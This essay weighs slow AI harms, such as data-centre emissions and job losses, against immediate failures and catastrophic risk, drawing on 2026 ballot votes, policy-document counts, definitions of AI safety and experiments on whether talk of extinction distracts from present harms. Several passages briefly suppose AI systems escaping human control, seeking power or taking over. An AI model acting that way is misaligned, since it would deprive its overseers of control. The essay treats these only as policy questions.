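On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that they sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B.

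A vote is stronger evidence of priorities than a poll because a town that turns away a data centre may give up tax revenue and construction work, while people answering a poll give up nothing. These voters were willing to accept that loss, or did not believe the benefits would reach them.

The vote results do not show which harms voters were trying to prevent. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. People worried about higher electricity bills, the climate or noise would all have voted the same way. All of these are indirect harms, but only some are environmental. A town's refusal may also do little for the climate if the developer builds the same data centre in the next county.

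The votes were also local, and places where people already objected to a project were more likely to hold one, so the results do not represent the whole country. No voter had to choose between limiting data centres and, for example, testing chatbots more strictly for leaks. The votes therefore show that many people take the local effects seriously, but not that they rank them above technical failures.

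Voters have no comparable decision to make about job displacement. Although a town can refuse permission for a building, it cannot easily stop its employers from using a model that runs elsewhere.

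## Whether slow harms should rank below immediate failures

People can fear the wrong harms, so surveys and votes are not enough to decide whether slow harms should rank below immediate failures. That depends on the reasons for ranking them lower. The usual reasons are good, but most of them are reasons to act later or to have someone else act, and few show that a slow harm matters less.

### Time to correct course

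If a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose, the hospital has to fix the model immediately because a patient may die within hours. A government that notices a fall in hiring can take a year to find out why, and waiting has some value because the evidence improves. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in young Americans' employment AI caused, and a retraining scheme based on a wrong guess would prepare people for the wrong jobs.

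*Astra* (2026) is a taxonomy of 37 classes of AI risk in Indian digital services such as schooling and lending. It leaves out economy-wide job losses because they "cannot yet be verified in present deployments".

The chance to prevent a slow harm can pass before the evidence is clear. Suppose a profession halves its intake of trainees from 2026 to 2030, and researchers establish in 2031 that this was a mistake. Even if every employer starts hiring again immediately, the profession will be short of people with ten years' experience from 2036 to 2040. A company that installs gas-fired generators at a data centre makes a similarly long commitment.

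Fast and slow harms can both be irreversible. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Three of the speakers argued that there would be no second chance after a failure of AI safety, and another argued that civilisation could permanently lose its competence by depending on AI.

A better rule than speed would be to ask whether the evidence is likely to be good enough to act on before it is too late for action to help. If so, waiting is sensible. This rule favours early action on new generators and more patience about a fall in pay that a government could compensate for later.

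### Ministries that already exist

Energy regulators can refuse permits, and labour ministries can pay benefits and run retraining. An AI company's safety team would do both jobs worse and has no mandate from voters to do either.

This may be one reason AI policy covers slow harms so thinly. Of the 684 US federal documents in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, 332 mention the security of AI systems, 38 mention environmental harm and 36 mention inequality or job quality. The collection typically excludes laws that apply to everyone, such as limits on air pollution, so a harm with few mentions may still be well regulated.

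But these ministries do not decide when a company releases a model or what the model can do. A labour ministry may learn about a new model's abilities only when the public does, and several of the federal documents took more than a year to become law. The slowest took 664 days, although it was a flood-forecasting measure that treated AI only as a possible research subject. OpenAI, by comparison, launched GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

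This objection is stronger for jobs than for electricity, because a data centre needs permits but an employer can adopt a model without any.

### What a developer can fix

Developers might reasonably concentrate on harms they can fix, because an engineer told to "reduce inequality" has nothing to test. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the Scoping Argument: criticism of whole social systems tends to produce recommendations that are hard to build into a model. Saeri and colleagues likewise assign risks from market structure to competition policy and labour protections rather than to developers' safety teams.

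Developers control the size of their models, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring electricity use. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an actor who can do a lot about environmental harm but little about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. If developers ranked risks only by what they can fix, electricity use might be near the top.

Developers also influence which work AI takes over. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticise a rapid shift from tools that assist people to tools that replace them, and fault researchers for building benchmarks that ignore the effect on workers. They cite a study in which advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's release.

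However, assisting workers and replacing them are hard to separate. Hazra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished 55.8% faster. If that means 55.8% more work per hour, a firm with a fixed amount of programming to do would need about 36% fewer hours, even though the tool replaced nobody directly. An AI developer has less control over its effect on jobs than over its electricity use, because employers decide what to do with the time saved.

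### Neglected risks and the worst outcomes

An extra million dollars usually achieves more on a problem that few people have worked on. Governments already spend heavily on climate change and unemployment, but comparatively little on preventing AI systems from escaping human control. *Big bang, low bar* argues that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

Catastrophic risk seems to be neglected even within AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that 28 (1.3%) were about catastrophic risk. But how neglected a harm seems depends on what one counts. Climate policy has large budgets, yet few people measure the emissions of particular AI models.

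The argument also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Suppose $10 million spent on preventing an AI takeover would reduce that chance by a thousandth of its value, while the same money spent on cleaner generators would prevent 1,000 deaths. Since extinction would kill about 8 billion people, the takeover work would prevent 240,000 deaths on average if the chance is 3%, but only 800 if it is 0.01%.

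The figure of a thousandth is also a guess. If the work reduced the chance by only a millionth of its starting value, it would prevent 240 deaths on average even at 3%, and the generators would be the better choice. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts how well any measure would work, so their ranking cannot provide a better figure.

Some writers reverse the ranking. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that labour displacement, bias and concentrated computing power are already observable, while the developments that must precede an AI catastrophe had not occurred. It treats job displacement as demonstrated, whereas *Astra*, published about two months later, excludes economy-wide job losses as speculative. Both positions are too simple, given how much researchers disagree about why hiring fell. Evidence that ends in 2025 also reveals little about models released since.

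Slow harms may also contribute to the worst outcomes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing kinds of AI could increase existential risk from sources that researchers had already identified. To the extent that this is true, reducing slow harms also helps prevent catastrophe.

### Gains and losses for different people

AI might save more energy than it uses, and cheaper services might create as many jobs as they remove. If so, the harms could look small compared with the benefits.

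Suppose software saves a million customers $100 each and costs 1,000 bookkeepers $50,000 each. The customers gain $100 million and the bookkeepers lose $50 million, a net gain of $50 million. The customers could compensate the bookkeepers in full and still keep $50 each. But they probably won't unless a government arranges it, and the bookkeepers will be worse off. Hazra and colleagues expect the gains from AI to go disproportionately to capital owners and highly skilled workers.

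The same applies to the environment. Energy savings in a distant factory do not clean the air beside a data centre's generators.

A net benefit is a good reason to use AI, but the harm is still worth reducing, because a society can often reduce it and keep most of the benefit. For example, a hospital may rightly adopt a model that finds more tumours than its doctors did, and still investigate every tumour the model misses.

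### What "AI safety" should cover

How researchers define AI safety affects who gets funding, who publishes where and whom ministers consult. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions. Under the Safety Conception, research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each is.

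Smoke from a data centre's power supply and the loss of a bookkeeper's job both clearly count as safety problems under the Safety Conception, but they don't fit easily into the other two conceptions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition with two tests. A good definition should explain what the field's existing research has in common, and it should help reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first test because most technical researchers experiment on present models. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent systems would seek power, which has long been central to the field.

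On the second test, both narrow definitions lower the priority of some projects before anyone has considered their merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that a company could talk about safety from future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

Some people may worry that a broader field would do less to prevent catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on preventing catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduced the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

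The case for including slow harms in the field is convincing, but it does not show how high they should rank. It also depends on people being able to compare the merits of very different projects. If they can't, a narrower group with clear tests might prevent more harm than a broad one that spends its time arguing about priorities.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Even the broad definition could therefore partly exclude a future in which people are prosperous but have no influence.

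In practice the field may be closer to the Engineering Conception than the Catastrophic one. *Whose Safety?* found that abstracts tend to describe what a model does, such as producing a bad output, rather than who is affected, and that 37% describe no harm. The share that mention harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places. Specialists would then at least see each other's work. It is unknown whether this would lead a company to cut its emissions.

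### Whether one worry crowds out another

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, citing existential risk. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) replied from the political left that companies exaggerate AI's power, but its dangers are real and unions and governments should confront them together.

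The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is true only if such talk causes something that takes attention or money away from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the steps in this argument and finds several weak. For instance, critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms.

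Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether discussing existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate ones, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The immediate risks included bias, misinformation and job losses.

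The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate risks.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 (1–5) | Not measured | Not measured |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not reported | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) | +0.07 | +0.11 |

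If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers would be negative. The only negative one is May's fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and the margin of error there, roughly −0.2 to +0.4, makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. The headlines did increase ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June.

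Research on other threats suggests the same conclusion. Some psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change.

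People can become more concerned about two risks at once, but a company with a fixed budget can only put more resources into one risk by taking them from something else. If it has 20 safety researchers and assigns five more of them to loss of control, five fewer are left for everything else. Hoes and Gilardi's study did not test this trade-off, because its participants had no staff or money to divide. They were also members of the public who had read a few headlines, whereas a research director may hear the same argument from colleagues for years.

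The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

Document counts give a rough indication of what institutions focus on. US federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals no more often than environmental harm, though 10 documents cover AI pursuing its own goals well, compared with 2 for environmental harm. Security gets far more attention than either. Papers on catastrophic risk are also few, so fear of extinction is unlikely to be the main reason slow harms receive so little attention, and ordinary technical problems take up much more of that attention.

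However, the International AI Safety Report is one clear example of a trade-off, because it dropped its section on the environment in 2026 when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks. Researchers would need to follow the budgets and staff of the same organisations over several years to find out how common such trade-offs are.

### Harm to future people

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The delay doesn't make the wound less painful. By the same reasoning, an illness that a data centre's emissions cause in 2090 matters as much as one they cause today. The later illness may still deserve less weight if it is less certain, just as somebody might pick up the glass before the child comes along. This discount for uncertainty should shrink if the evidence improves.

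Parfit also pointed out that large policies change where people live and whom they meet, and so which children are born. Somebody born in 2150 into a hotter world might never have existed under a different energy policy, so it is hard to say that the policy made that person worse off. The same reasoning applies to almost all long-term damage. Parfit thought such a policy could be just as objectionable even if it made no particular person worse off.

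Opinions differ more about people who would never be born. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and many of them see AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. A project that reduced the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and these count equally, the average rises by 1 million.

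*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the probability of an AI catastrophe weaken the case for prioritising it and make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. A very large number of future lives can compensate for a low probability, but not for one close to zero or for a project that achieves nothing.

Concern for future people is a reason to give most weight to permanent harms, whether sudden or slow. A gradual loss of human influence that nobody could reverse would affect every later generation, much as a sudden takeover would. Carbon dioxide emissions would also rank high relative to their size, because they warm the climate for centuries. A fall in hiring that ended within ten years would rank lower, even though it would still harm the people who never got a first job.

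### One ranked list or several institutions

A single ranked list is useful when one person controls one budget, even if its comparisons are rough. But a hospital's software team, an energy regulator and a labour ministry have separate budgets, so each can put a different harm first. The hospital team can leave electricity use off its list without implying that the regulator should do the same.

The British government partly works this way, with separate documents for acute and chronic risks. The science department also has an AI risk register, which, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

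A division of labour works only if somebody is responsible for each harm. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility but none takes it on in practice. The AI entry in the UK Government's chronic risks analysis shows how this could happen. It says that automation could reduce income tax revenue, that AI could increase energy use, and that monitoring AI's influence on employment is crucial. Its three examples of measures against AI risk are the AI Security Institute, a health service AI laboratory and a security research laboratory, none of which is responsible for jobs or electricity. Other departments may be doing this work, but the entry does not name them.

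The responsible institution also needs information and the power to act on it. If a developer's tests show that a new model can do most of a bookkeeper's work, the labour ministry should hear about it before the release. Without money for retraining, however, the ministry could do little to stop the harm from growing. Similarly, energy figures that developers give to an AI regulator are of little use unless they reach the people who plan the grid.

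Each institution also needs a date or a measurement that triggers a new review. The British government plans to publish its next chronic risks analysis before the end of the current Parliament. Hiring could fall for several years before then, so whoever is responsible for employment would need their own trigger.

Somebody has to settle conflicts between institutions. A safety regulator might require more monitoring of models, which uses electricity, while an energy regulator is trying to limit demand on the same grid. Neither regulator could resolve this from its own list of risks, so a cabinet committee or similar body would have to compare the two harms directly.
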